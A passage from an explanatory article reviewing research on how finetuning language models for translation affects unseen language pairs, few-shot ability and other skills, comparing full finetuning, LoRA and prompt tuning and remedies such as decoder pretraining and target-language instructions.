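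To check whether this explained the failures, Gu and colleagues ran a language identification program on their models' outputs during training and estimated the same quantity. As it rose, the BLEU scores on untrained pairs fell. The untrained pairs were also very sensitive to training settings. Nearly all the settings they tried gave equally good results on the trained pairs, but some made the untrained pairs fail completely. Untrained pairs could even get worse while the trained ones were still improving. In one Russian→Chinese example, the model wrote Chinese early in training, then mixed in English words, and eventually wrote only English.

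They tried two remedies. The first was to pretrain the decoder with the source sentence blanked out, using the same data as the normal training that followed. The decoder then had only the marker and the previous words to predict from, so it had to learn that the marker determines the language. The second was back-translation, which uses a model to create the missing pairs. For example, the model might translate the French half of the English–French data into Spanish, which yields Spanish→French training examples with machine-written sources and human-written targets.

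| Average BLEU on untrained pairs | German, Spanish, French | German, Italian, Dutch, Romanian | Arabic, Russian, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.4 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| With decoder pretraining | 32.6 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| With back-translation | 33.4 | 24.3 | 37.1 |
| Translating twice, through English | 31.5 | 22.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on real data for every pair | 34.4 | 24.8 | 36.8 |

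In the third column, decoder pretraining doubled the average score without adding any new sentences, and raised Russian→Chinese from 14.9 to 43.3. The ordinary model must have been able to learn nearly everything it needed for Russian→Chinese from the English pairs, and failed largely because it wrote in the wrong language. It also scored well on the trained pairs (44.5), so testing only those pairs would have missed the problem.

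Like Gu's decoder pretraining, a language model's pretraining teaches it to write each language well, but later finetuning can still build the false association. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) applies Gu's explanation to finetuned language models and argues that it makes unseen pairs harder than unseen languages. A model finetuned on German–English and English–Czech learns to associate German input with English output, which interferes with translating German into Czech. It learns no such association for Ukrainian, which was not in the finetuning data, so nothing similar interferes with translating Ukrainian into English.

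### What the argument predicts

The predictions depend on what the finetuning data contained, as well as on which language is new.

After finetuning on one translation direction, translation from a new source language into the same target language should degrade least, and may improve. For example, if a model finetuned on English→German always outputs German, whatever the instruction, it will still use the right language for French→German. But performance should hold up only if the base model can interpret French. Otherwise the output should be fluent German with the wrong meaning.

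Translation into an unseen language should suffer most when the finetuning data had only one target language. After English→German finetuning, a model asked to translate English into French should often produce German. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* found a similar problem with other languages, where models finetuned to translate into English often repeated an English sentence when asked to translate it. The loss should be smaller if the finetuning data went from English into several languages, because the model then had to use the instruction to pick the output language.

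The two arguments lead to different predictions for an unseen language pair. Johnson's reasoning implies that German→French should work after finetuning on English paired with German and French in both directions, because the model has been trained to read German and to write French. Gu's implies that the model should tend to write English instead. Liu and Niehues found the result Gu's reasoning predicts in one Llama-3 model, whose share of output in the right language on unseen pairs fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. If Gu's explanation is right, adding some pairs without English to the finetuning data should prevent much of this loss, even when the tested pair is not among them.

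## What happened when one language pair was finetuned by three methods?

Zhang and colleagues finetuned models to translate from English into German or Chinese, using full finetuning, LoRA or prompt tuning. They then had the models translate into the same target language from five other languages, which should be the easiest kind of transfer. Finetuning could improve translation from these languages. LoRA and prompt tuning generally did better on them than full finetuning, especially with the larger models.

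Zhang and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Most of it is about how the loss on the trained task falls as the model and the dataset grow. The tests of other abilities take up a short part of the discussion and some of the appendix, and the experiment was not designed around them.

### The models and the finetuning data

The Google researchers pretrained two sets of models, one on about 280 billion tokens of English and German and the other on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. Each set had models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion weights, none of them trained to follow instructions. The pretraining method came from *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) and uses ordinary text in each language, without translation pairs.

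Models pretrained this way can translate well when the prompt contains examples, a few-shot ability that finetuning could damage. With five examples, Garcia and colleagues' 8-billion-weight English–German model scored 74.9 on BLEURT when translating into German, against 76.4 for Google Translate. Their English–Chinese model scored 62.6 into Chinese, against 69.5.

For finetuning, Zhang and colleagues used standard collections of sentence pairs, 4.5 million for English→German and 25 million for English→Chinese. They also finetuned models to summarise news articles in English, German, French and Spanish. The number of examples depended on the method:

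| Task | Full finetuning | LoRA and prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English→German | 100,000 to 4.5 million | 8,000 to 100,000 |
| English→Chinese | 1 million to 25 million | 8,000 to 100,000 |
| Summarisation | 100,000 to 900,000 | 8,000 to 100,000 |

By default, LoRA had rank 4 and prompt tuning had 100 trainable vectors. The researchers ran each setting three times on different random subsets of the data and averaged the results. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate development set.

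### How the loss falls with more data

Zhang and colleagues fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the amount of data and one other quantity:

$$\hat{L}(X,D)=\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}\,D^{\beta}}+E$$

D is the number of finetuning examples, and X is the other quantity, such as the number of weights in the model. The researchers estimated A, α, β and E from their experiments. The first term is the reducible loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large X and D become.

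They also tried a formula that adds separate terms for X and D. They kept the multiplied version because, on average, it was slightly better at predicting results they had left out of the fitting. Under that version, ten times as much data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss from a small model as from a large one.

That fraction depends only on β. For English→German, β was 0.15 with full finetuning, 0.081 with LoRA and 0.051 with prompt tuning. Ten times the data therefore multiplies the reducible loss by:

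- 10^−0.15, or about 0.71, with full finetuning
- 10^−0.081, or about 0.83, with LoRA
- 10^−0.051, or about 0.89, with prompt tuning

If the reducible loss started at 0.40 in each case, it would fall to 0.28 with full finetuning, 0.33 with LoRA and 0.36 with prompt tuning. Halving it would take about 100 times as much data with full finetuning, 5,000 times with LoRA and 800,000 times with prompt tuning. The last two figures are far outside anything the researchers tried, but they illustrate how little LoRA and prompt tuning gained from more data.

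The three methods came out in the same order on every task:

| Data exponent β | Full finetuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→German | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| English→Chinese | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Summarisation | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

A larger base model helped much more than a larger finetuning dataset. For English→German, doubling the model's size cuts the reducible loss by about 30% with full finetuning, 22% with LoRA and 24% with prompt tuning. Doubling the finetuning data cuts it by about 10%, 5% and 3%, respectively. Increasing the number of parameters added by LoRA or prompt tuning had almost no effect. According to the fitted exponent, raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 128 would make the reducible loss about 0.6% higher.

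The methods differ in A and E as well as β, so a large β doesn't make full finetuning the best choice for a small dataset. Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat more, and full finetuning for millions. The dataset sizes at which one method overtook another varied so much between tasks that those for one task were little use for another.

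Researchers have continued to use the law. For example, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the law's data term to estimate the loss on each kind of text in a finetuning mixture.

But the law predicts loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean better translations. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between loss and BLEURT score, which should be close to −1 if translations improve as loss falls. Across model sizes on English→German, it was −0.99 for both LoRA and prompt tuning but only −0.18 for full finetuning, so with full finetuning the loss barely predicted translation quality, even on the trained task. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task* (2024) found that the relation between the amount of pretraining data and translation quality after finetuning changes with the choice of metric and with how well the pretraining text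 matches the task.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the English→German exponents over different ranges of dataset size, using datasets of 100,000 examples or more for full finetuning and smaller ones for the other two methods. If the true curves are not exact power laws, part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.051 could come from the different ranges rather than the methods.

### Zero-shot translation from five other languages

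The researchers ran the zero-shot tests on Flores200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. They tested the German models on translation into German from French, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Polish. They tested the Chinese models on translation into Chinese from the same languages, with German in place of Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues plot the average BLEURT score over the five source languages for different model sizes and amounts of finetuning data. They conclude that finetuning could "elicit and improve the generalization for closely related tasks", although the translations were still poor overall. Whether finetuning helped depended on both the method and the task.

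English→German training can improve Hindi→German translation even though the training data contains no Hindi. One likely reason is that these base models had never learned to follow instructions. Given a Hindi sentence and no examples, such a model may continue the text instead of translating it. Finetuning would teach it to answer with a German translation, using whatever Hindi it had learned in pretraining.

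The average over five languages could also hide losses in some of them. French seems more likely to have gained than Hindi, because it shares an alphabet and many words with English.

It is also unclear what the improvement is measured against. The charts for the one-shot tests, which put one worked example in the prompt, show the score of the model without finetuning as a baseline. The caption of the zero-shot chart does not include such a baseline. If "improve" means only that scores rose with more finetuning data, the finetuned models may not have beaten the base model.

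The advantage of LoRA and prompt tuning was clearest when the base model was large. For Chinese, though, the largest model is a weak test because its pretraining was unstable and it performed worse than the researchers expected from the smaller models' results. They suspect that finetuning made this problem more visible.

### Few-shot ability

The appendix has stronger evidence of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues tested the finetuned models with one worked example in the prompt on all three tasks, and with five on the two translation tasks. Full finetuning lowered the scores in most cases, and more finetuning data often lowered them further. Models trained with LoRA or prompt tuning kept most of their few-shot ability, regardless of model size or amount of pretraining. The one-shot charts include the base model's score, so they show performance before and after finetuning.

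The tests covered the same tasks as the finetuning, which makes the drop more surprising. A model that has just trained on millions of English–German pairs can presumably still write German. But each finetuning example was a single source text with its target, never a prompt with several solved examples followed by a new one. The fully finetuned model may have started translating the solved examples instead of using them as a guide. In that case it would have specialised in one prompt format without losing any knowledge of either language. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish this from other kinds of failure.

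Either way, users lose a useful way to adapt the model. Garcia and colleagues showed that five well-chosen examples could make a model of this kind write more or less formally, or use a particular region's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also note that few-shot prompts are effective for adapting a model to a new subject area. If full finetuning weakens the model's ability to learn from such examples, the developer gets a model that translates better but is harder to adjust without further training.

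### Unequal amounts of training

The three methods are hard to compare, mainly because full finetuning used much more data. For translation into Chinese, the smallest dataset for full finetuning had a million examples, ten times as many as the largest dataset for LoRA or prompt tuning. For translation into German, the only dataset size used with all three methods was 100,000 examples.

Even at that size, the amount of training could differ between methods. Zhang and colleagues processed 128 examples per update with full finetuning and 16 with the other methods, and stopped after 100 passes through the data or 200,000 updates, whichever came first. With 100,000 examples, full finetuning could process up to 10 million examples, counting repeats, while LoRA and prompt tuning had to stop at 3.2 million. With all 4.5 million German pairs, full finetuning could process 25.6 million. These are upper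 limits, since the researchers kept the best version from each run, which may have come much earlier.

The few-shot scores of the fully finetuned models usually fell as the dataset grew, so some of the damage came from the amount of training. Liu and Niehues later found that forgetting increased as they went from 12,000 to 1.2 million sentences per language pair, all from the same source. Someone who compares a model fully finetuned on a million sentence pairs with a LoRA model trained on 50,000 can't tell how much of the difference is due to LoRA.

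The learning rates are another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each method by searching for the best translation performance on the smallest model, then used those settings for every size. They had no reason to prefer settings that preserved other abilities. A rate that suits a model of one billion weights may also be too high for one of 16 billion.

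Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much a model can forget when finetuning settings are chosen only by their score on the new task. They used supervised finetuning to teach the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to call software tools, and compared two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The more aggressive combination scored 1.03 points higher on the new task, so ordinary tuning would have selected it, but the gentler one scored 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge questions, one gentler setting beat an aggressive one on the new task and caused almost no forgetting.

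Full finetuning might therefore have done better in the 2024 experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. LoRA and prompt tuning might have improved too, since Zhang and colleagues tuned them in the same way. The learning rate was 0.001 for full finetuning, 0.01 for LoRA and 0.3 for prompt tuning, but these rates apply to different sets of weights, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour more.

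### What the base models could lose

The base model was pretrained on two languages, neither of which was a test source language, but the models had probably been trained on a little text in the test source languages anyway. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language identification program over several collections of supposedly English text. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the largest collections this came to hundreds of millions of tokens. In the data for Google's T5, which its developers had filtered to keep only English, the most common other language made up about 0.05%. At that rate, 280 billion tokens would contain about 140 million tokens of one other language.

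Small amounts like this can be useful. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that RoBERTa, a model pretrained on English, could identify parts of speech in other languages, and that it tended to do better in languages with more stray text in its training data (a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7). They argue that such tests should not count as zero-shot, because the model has already seen the language.

So the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had learned only a little of the source languages before finetuning, though perhaps much more of some than of others. The poor translations are therefore weak evidence of forgetting, since the models had little to forget. The zero-shot test mostly measured how well each method let the model use the little it had learned. It is risky to extend the result to a base model that already translates well between dozens of languages, since finetuning could do much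 more harm to that model.

Translating from German into English would have been a better test of forgetting. The English–German models also had a real ability in this direction, where Garcia and colleagues' model scored 74.1 with five examples. Both languages were well represented in pretraining, and finetuning on English→German might have damaged that ability. But Zhang and colleagues tested only translation into the target language used in finetuning, so a model that had lost the ability to write anything except German could still have done well on every zero-shot test they gave to the German models.

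### The explanation from frozen weights

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better generalisation of LoRA and prompt tuning mostly to the frozen weights, which let the finetuned model keep what the base model learned. They recommend these methods to anyone worried about losing general ability.

The explanation is plausible and fits the few-shot results. But a model's behaviour can change even when its original weights are frozen. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the models trained with LoRA and prompt tuning received less training and so stayed closer to the base model. A fully finetuned model might keep just as much of its ability on other tasks if its training stopped early enough.

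The researchers trained LoRA adapters with ranks from 4 to 128. All of them left the original weights frozen, but the lower ranks restricted how the model could change much more. Comparing zero-shot translation across these ranks could partly test what protects the model's other abilities. If freezing the weights protects them, rank should make little difference, but if restricting the change does, higher ranks should cause more forgetting. However, the researchers reported the effect of rank only on the trained tasks, and their zero-shot and few-shot comparisons varied the model's size and the amount of data.

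A more direct test would be to use the same training examples for every method. In 2025, Liu and Niehues used the same translation data for LoRA and full finetuning and found no clear advantage for LoRA.

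## Do multilingual models keep the language pairs they were not trained on?

Multilingual models often keep their ability to translate between language pairs they were not trained on, and finetuning on a few languages can even improve translation between others. How much a model loses depends on its size, the amount of finetuning data and which languages the data pairs together. In the most detailed experiment so far, one model became much worse at translating between languages in its finetuning data, and mostly wrote in the wrong language, because the data had paired each of them only with English.

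COMET scores in this section are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Llama 2 and the Tower models

Richburg and Carpuat (2024), in *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?*, compared Llama 2 with Tower, a family of translation models that other researchers had built from it. They tested all 132 directions among 12 languages and sorted them by how much help Tower's finetuning data gave:

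- 10 directions, between English and five other languages, were fully supervised.
- 92 directions included at least one language from the data, but not as a trained pair.
- 30 directions had no language from the data.

The average COMET score rose in all three groups, so training on some languages helped with others. On average, the 13-billion-parameter Tower model beat a small version of NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation system for 200 languages. But Tower's scores varied much more in the second and third groups than in the first, and its worst results were consistently worse than NLLB's.

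Some of the poor translations were in the wrong language. When Tower translated into Icelandic, which was not in the finetuning data, only about 40% of the output was in Icelandic. Korean was in the data, and over 90% of the output was in Korean, but the translations were still poor. One possible reason is that Llama 2's vocabulary splits Korean text into more than three times as many tokens as English. More finetuning might fix the Icelandic problem without improving the Korean translations much.

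These results can't show what finetuning did on its own, because Tower's developers trained it in two stages. They first continued Llama 2's pretraining on ordinary text and translations, then finetuned it on instructions. In the 7-billion-weight model, continued pretraining had already lowered the scores of a few directions, including English–Swedish and German–Ukrainian, below Llama 2's before any finetuning.

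### Finetuning from the same starting point

Stap and Monz separated continued pretraining from finetuning in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*. They took the Tower model after continued pretraining and finetuned it themselves on about 2,000 sentences per translation direction. They scored output in the wrong language as zero.

They finetuned their 13-billion-parameter model on ten translation directions, all into or out of English, and tested it on pairs in which neither language was in the finetuning data, such as Czech and Polish. Its score fell from 46.5 to 15.4, and the share of output in the wrong language rose from 39% to 80%. When they added the other 20 directions among the same six training languages, such as German→Korean, that share was 22%, lower than before finetuning.

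This supports the prediction from Gu and colleagues' work that pairs without English should protect other pairs. It also suggests that the false association can be broader than "German input means English output". The model saw no Czech in finetuning, so it could not have learned a rule there about Czech in particular, but it may have learned to translate any non-English input into English.

The larger dataset had three times as many examples, so Stap and Monz changed the amount of data along with its variety. Finetuning on it still did less damage, so more data isn't always more harmful. The smaller model, with 7 billion weights, improved on the untrained pairs after the same ten-direction finetuning that harmed the larger one. Stap and Monz suspect that the larger model overfitted to the narrow data.

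Training only on English pairs can reduce wrong-language output in untrained directions. In *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, Zan, Shen and colleagues (2024) finetuned the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA on English paired with German and Chinese. Across ten untrained directions, the share of output in the wrong language fell from 83.0% to 41.9%. On a second dataset, it fell from 99.8% to 92.5%. Liu and Niehues cite this work as evidence of forgetting, but the model was already bad at these directions before finetuning and produced the right language more often afterwards.

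### Model size and the amount of data

Liu and Niehues tried to explain why some researchers had found severe forgetting while others had found improvement. They finetuned two versions of M2M-124, a translation-only model, with 0.2 and 0.6 billion weights. They also finetuned three instruction-tuned language models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. In both datasets they used, every sentence pair had English on one side.

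| | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 117,000 | 54 million |
| Languages paired with English | Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian, Chinese | Javanese, Malay, Tagalog |
| Languages left out | Hebrew, Japanese, Ukrainian | Indonesian |

After finetuning on the small dataset, the models forgot very little, except for Llama 3 on unseen pairs. They all forgot more after finetuning on the large one, and the translation-only models fell almost to 0 BLEU in some directions. The larger M2M and Qwen models forgot less than the smaller ones.

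The two datasets also differ in languages and translation quality, so Liu and Niehues took samples of three sizes from the large dataset to check that the amount of data mattered. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores barely changed. With 120,000, the models began to forget, especially when translating into Indonesian. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe, though milder than with the full dataset.

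This is good evidence that long training on a few languages can damage a model's ability on other language pairs. It doesn't show whether the damage comes from the number of different sentences or the number of weight updates. Training continued until the loss on held-out data stopped improving, so a larger dataset could also mean many more updates.

Experiments from 2026 used both much smaller and much larger amounts of data, although none repeated this study. Among the smaller ones, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes training NLLB with LoRA on at most 1,000 sentences in one language. The researchers then tested the models on French, Hindi and Russian, which they had left out of training. Across 39 tests after reinforcement learning, scores on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, rose by 0.34 points on average and fell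 by at most 0.16. After supervised finetuning, the largest drop was 0.75 points, on Hindi. So little training was unlikely to cause much forgetting, so these results don't show that either method would be safe with more.

At the other end, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, fully finetuned a 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model to translate between English and 19 African languages. Their main dataset had about 216 million examples, mostly machine-translated. This is the combination that Liu and Niehues would consider most dangerous, a small model with an enormous dataset. They tested it on two groups of languages missing from the African data:

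- On eight other African languages, the model improved, according to a version of COMET designed for African languages. Other metrics showed losses on a few of them.
- On 38 Asian and European languages, the model got much worse. Its error score on MetricX, a neural metric on which lower is better, was 86.0% worse than before.

So knowing that a language was missing from the data is not enough to predict whether the model will get worse at it. One likely reason for the difference is that some of the African languages have close relatives in the data. Sepedi, for example, is very similar to Tswana. Another is that the base model was already poor at many of these languages, so it had more room to improve and less ability to lose.

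After training on African languages, the model seems to have become worse mainly at writing Asian and European languages. Gritta and colleagues report that translation into English held up well, so they added 24 million sentence pairs from English into the other languages. This reduced the MetricX loss from 86.0% to 10.3% without making the African translations worse. The smaller loss when translating into English matches the expectation that finetuning should harm translation from an unseen language less than translation into one.

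In *PATMT2*, Su and Cheng (2026) ran a weaker test on a larger model. They used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter translation model on millions of patent texts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, then tested it on one sentence in each of 38 other languages. It translated 34 of the sentences correctly, but for Tamil it repeated one word 1,949 times, and for Uyghur it translated its own instructions instead of the sentence. Su and Cheng don't report the original model's answers to the same sentences, so some of these failures may have existed before the patent training. They also warn that one sentence per language isn't enough to estimate a retention rate.

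### Instructions and language markers

M2M uses a special marker to specify each language, much like Google's 2016 system, whereas Qwen takes an ordinary instruction to translate from one named language into another. After training on the large dataset, the 0.6-billion-weight M2M model got much worse at translating into Indonesian, while the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model got only slightly worse.

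Liu and Niehues suspected that the instructions were protecting Qwen. To test this, they finetuned the small Qwen model again with markers in place of instructions.

| Qwen2.5 0.5B, translating into Indonesian | Average COMET | Average BLEU | COMET from English | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 64.0 | 8.0 | 71.6 | 11.8 |
| Finetuned with instructions | 65.3 | 6.8 | 80.9 | 19.2 |
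| Finetuned with markers | 60.9 | 5.2 | 72.1 | 14.0 |

The instructions gave better results than the markers on every measure. During pretraining and instruction tuning, a model learns to follow instructions and what "Indonesian" means. It can still use the word after finetuning on Malay and Tagalog, but nothing in its training lets it learn what the marker for Indonesian means.

Liu and Niehues conclude that the ability to follow instructions matters more for retention than whether a model has M2M's encoder-decoder design. Their experiment is better evidence that instruction following matters than that the design matters less. M2M had learned its Indonesian marker before finetuning and then lost the ability to use it, while Qwen had probably never seen these markers. The Qwen test therefore shows that instructions carry over to a new language better than markers do, but it doesn't reproduce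 M2M's forgetting. Markers alone don't cause forgetting either, since NLLB also uses them and kept its other languages after training on 1,000 sentences.

The table also shows that the average BLEU score fell from 8.0 to 6.8 even with instructions, although COMET rose slightly. The Malay in the training data probably contributed to the large gain from English into Indonesian, because Malay and Indonesian are closely related. A language without a close relative in the training data might have gained less.

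### Unseen sources, targets and pairs

The results for Llama 3 on the small dataset are the best test of the expectation that related tasks suffer less. The unseen sources and targets are Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, translated into and out of English. The unseen pairs are the 20 directions among Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, all of which the model had seen with English but never with each other. (One later sentence in the paper describes both languages of an unseen pair as absent from the finetuning data, but this contradicts its own definition and list of test directions.)

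| Llama 3 8B, before → after finetuning | COMET | BLEU | Output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 76.9 → 81.4 | 26.0 → 30.0 | 97.9% → 96.7% |
| Unseen source | 81.1 → 82.8 | 29.5 → 31.8 | 97.9% → 98.4% |
| Unseen target | 71.8 → 79.6 | 14.8 → 15.5 | 93.5% → 94.1% |
| Unseen pair | 63.8 → 57.2 | 10.9 → 4.4 | 85.1% → 22.1% |

Translation from unseen source languages improved a little, as expected. Translation into unseen target languages also improved, probably because the finetuning data went from English into five languages rather than one. The size of the gain is uncertain, because COMET rose by 7.8 points and BLEU by only 0.7.

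The unseen pairs are the clear exception, with nearly four fifths of the output in the wrong language. The drop of 6.6 COMET points greatly understates this problem. If wrong-language output scored zero, the average after finetuning would be at most about 22.

Liu and Niehues attribute the failure to the association that Gu and colleagues described between a source language and English output. They add that these abilities may already have been fragile because pretraining data contains so much English. But Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights was trained on the same sentences and had no comparable drop in ability, so the association in the data can't be the whole explanation. The experiments don't show what made Llama 3 more vulnerable.

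Liu and Niehues left pairs with two unseen languages out of the table because performance on them had dropped severely in early experiments. Their results therefore don't show that completely untrained pairs are safer than unseen pairs.

An earlier experiment found a milder version of the same problem. In *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues finetuned XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion weights, on 16 translation directions. Even when neither language was in the finetuning data, the finetuned model scored 0.7 BLEU higher than the original model given eight examples in the prompt. It did worse than the original only when a trained direction was reversed (for example, translating French→German after training on German→French). On these reversed directions it scored 0.8 BLEU lower, and much of its output was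 in the wrong language. Training on about 30 language pairs instead of 16 turned this loss into a large gain, even though the added pairs involved none of the 13 languages in the study.

### Restoring the unseen pairs

The simplest remedy that Liu and Niehues tried was to write each instruction in the target language. For German→Czech, the model would receive its instruction in Czech. They used machine-translated instructions for this, during both finetuning and testing.

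For Llama 3 on unseen pairs, the share of output in the right language rose from 22.1% to 82.0%. The COMET score rose from 57.2 to 70.9, above its score of 63.8 before finetuning. Translation in the other directions did not get worse, and translation into unseen target languages improved slightly, from 79.6 to 80.3.

The new instructions probably help because they give the model a second clue to the output language. Whenever it wrote Czech in training, the instruction was in Czech too. A German sentence with a Czech instruction still resembles the German→English examples, but it now also resembles the English→Czech ones. Some of the gain over the original Llama 3 could come from a better prompt, however, because the published results don't include that model with target-language instructions.

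Changing the instructions only at test time seems less reliable. When Zan and colleagues tried this with their finetuned LLaMA, wrong-language output fell from 41.9% to 33.8% on average. It fell from 83.5% to 12.9% for English into Ukrainian, but rose from 18.3% to 32.1% for English into Russian.

They had more success with training on deliberately wrong instructions. For example, they took a German sentence with its English translation, changed the instruction to ask for Chinese, and trained the model to make the English translation less likely. The extra loss for such an example is

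$$-\log\bigl(1-P(y\mid \text{wrong instruction},\,x)\bigr)$$

which grows as the model gives the translation y a higher probability despite the wrong instruction. After just 100 updates that combined this with ordinary training, wrong-language output on their second dataset fell from 92.5% to 0.3%. The average BLEU score rose from 0.9 to only 6.1, so the model was now writing the right language but still translating badly.

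Another approach is cross-lingual alignment, which trains a model to give a sentence and its translation similar internal vectors. Liu and Niehues tested three versions. The first penalises the model if a small classifier can identify the source language from these vectors. The second pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, and the third also pushes unrelated sentences apart. In each case, if the vectors carry less information about the source language, the model is less able to use it to guess the output language.

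All three helped most on unseen pairs. In the smallest M2M model, ordinary finetuning on the large dataset lowered the COMET score on these pairs from 60.5 to 53.0. Alignment turned this loss into a gain of more than 10 points. In the larger M2M model, alignment added only 0.8 to 1.5 points over ordinary finetuning.

Alignment helped much less with languages missing from the finetuning data. Both M2M models still lost more than 10 points when translating into Indonesian, because making a model's internal representations of languages more similar does not teach it to use a language marker it has forgotten. Alignment raised Llama 3's score on unseen target languages by 0.7 points and made no significant difference for Qwen. For instruction-following models, Liu and Niehues recommend trying target-language instructions first, which is sensible because only the training text has to change.

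### LoRA and full finetuning on the same data

Liu and Niehues compared LoRA with full finetuning on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using both datasets, and found that the two methods caused about the same amount of forgetting. The Llama 3 model that lost its unseen language pairs had also been trained with LoRA, so freezing the original weights clearly did not prevent the loss there.

Other researchers have found that a model learning code or mathematics forgets less with LoRA than with full finetuning. Liu and Niehues suggest that translation is different because these models can already translate well, so even full finetuning needs to change them only a little. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same models on a less familiar task.

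Stap and Monz got a similar result with Tower. LoRA at rank 64 did about as well as full finetuning on trained directions and on those with one untrained language, but slightly worse when both languages were untrained.

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues usually used far more examples for full finetuning than for LoRA, so these experiments are better evidence on whether LoRA protects other languages when the data is the same. They make it more likely that much of LoRA's advantage in that study came from less training.

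However, Liu and Niehues applied LoRA to all the main matrices, partly to make it resemble full finetuning, and the model might have forgotten less with a more restricted version. They also used a learning rate of 0.0005 for LoRA and 0.0001 for full finetuning, which was unstable at higher rates. As with Zhang's experiment, different rates could change the result. They did not test prompts with worked examples, where Zhang and colleagues had found their clearest evidence that full finetuning does more damage.

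## Is the lost ability erased, or does the model only stop using it?

Both can happen. Much of the sudden loss early in finetuning is suppression, meaning the model still has the ability but no longer uses it when asked. Longer training also causes a slower decline that looks like erasure, at least for individual facts.

The model in the earlier example answers a request for a short English summary with a German translation. If finetuning only suppressed its ability to summarise, rewording the request or training the model a little on summaries of other texts might bring the ability back. If finetuning erased the ability, no prompt should work, and the model would have to learn to summarise almost from the beginning.

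Tests of recovery differ in how much they can show:

- A new prompt changes no weights, so whatever it recovers must have been in the finetuned model already.
- Brief retraining can teach the model something new. It is good evidence only if the test asks for things that the retraining data doesn't contain.
- A repair that uses the base model's weights can put back something that finetuning erased. Its success shows that the damage is repairable, not that the finetuned model still had the ability.

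A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt or repair might have worked.

### Specialising in a format

Wang, Si and colleagues gave an early account of suppression in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022, presented at ICLR 2024). Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a multilingual Google model that had only been pretrained. They finetuned all its parameters on RTE, a set of 2,490 sentence pairs. The model had to answer "True" if the first sentence implied the second and "False" otherwise.

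They then gave the model trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps of finetuning, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of these two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, where "format" means whatever the finetuning outputs have in common, such as their length, style or language.

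In another experiment, they finetuned mT5 on multiple-choice science questions, where the answer is always a letter from A to D. They then tested it on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where the answer is "True" or "False". The model scored 0%. Guessing "True" or "False" at random would get about half of these questions right, so the model must have scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format.

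To find out when a model learns the format, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels in RTE. The answers were still "True" and "False", but they no longer had anything to do with the sentences, so the format was almost all that the model could learn from them. They compared the gradient on the shuffled data with the gradient on the real data, using the same sentences for both. The gradient determines the direction in which a training step moves the weights. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two:

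$$\cos(g,\,g_{\text{format}})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{format}}\rVert}$$

g is the gradient on the real data, and g_format is the gradient on the shuffled data. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. At the start of finetuning the cosine was close to 1, so real labels moved the weights in nearly the same direction as random ones. After 400 steps on the real data, it had dropped to about 0.2. By then almost all the model's trivia answers were "True" or "False", and the remaining training mostly taught it which of the two was correct.

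None of this shows that the model still knew the trivia answers. Finetuning mT5 on RTE and English→French translation together provides better evidence that it did. With one example in the prompt, the original model answered 17.58% of the trivia questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.15% after finetuning on RTE alone and to 0.03% after finetuning on translation alone, but only to 15.76% after finetuning on both. Neither dataset was meant to teach trivia, so the most likely explanation is that training on two formats kept the model from using either one for everything. The mixture did not protect translation into German, which scored only 0.88 BLEU, and all the translations in the training data were in French.

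### Learning the format separately

If the format does the damage, it should help to store it somewhere removable. Wang and colleagues did this with a two-stage method called ProMoT, which combines prompt tuning with full finetuning:

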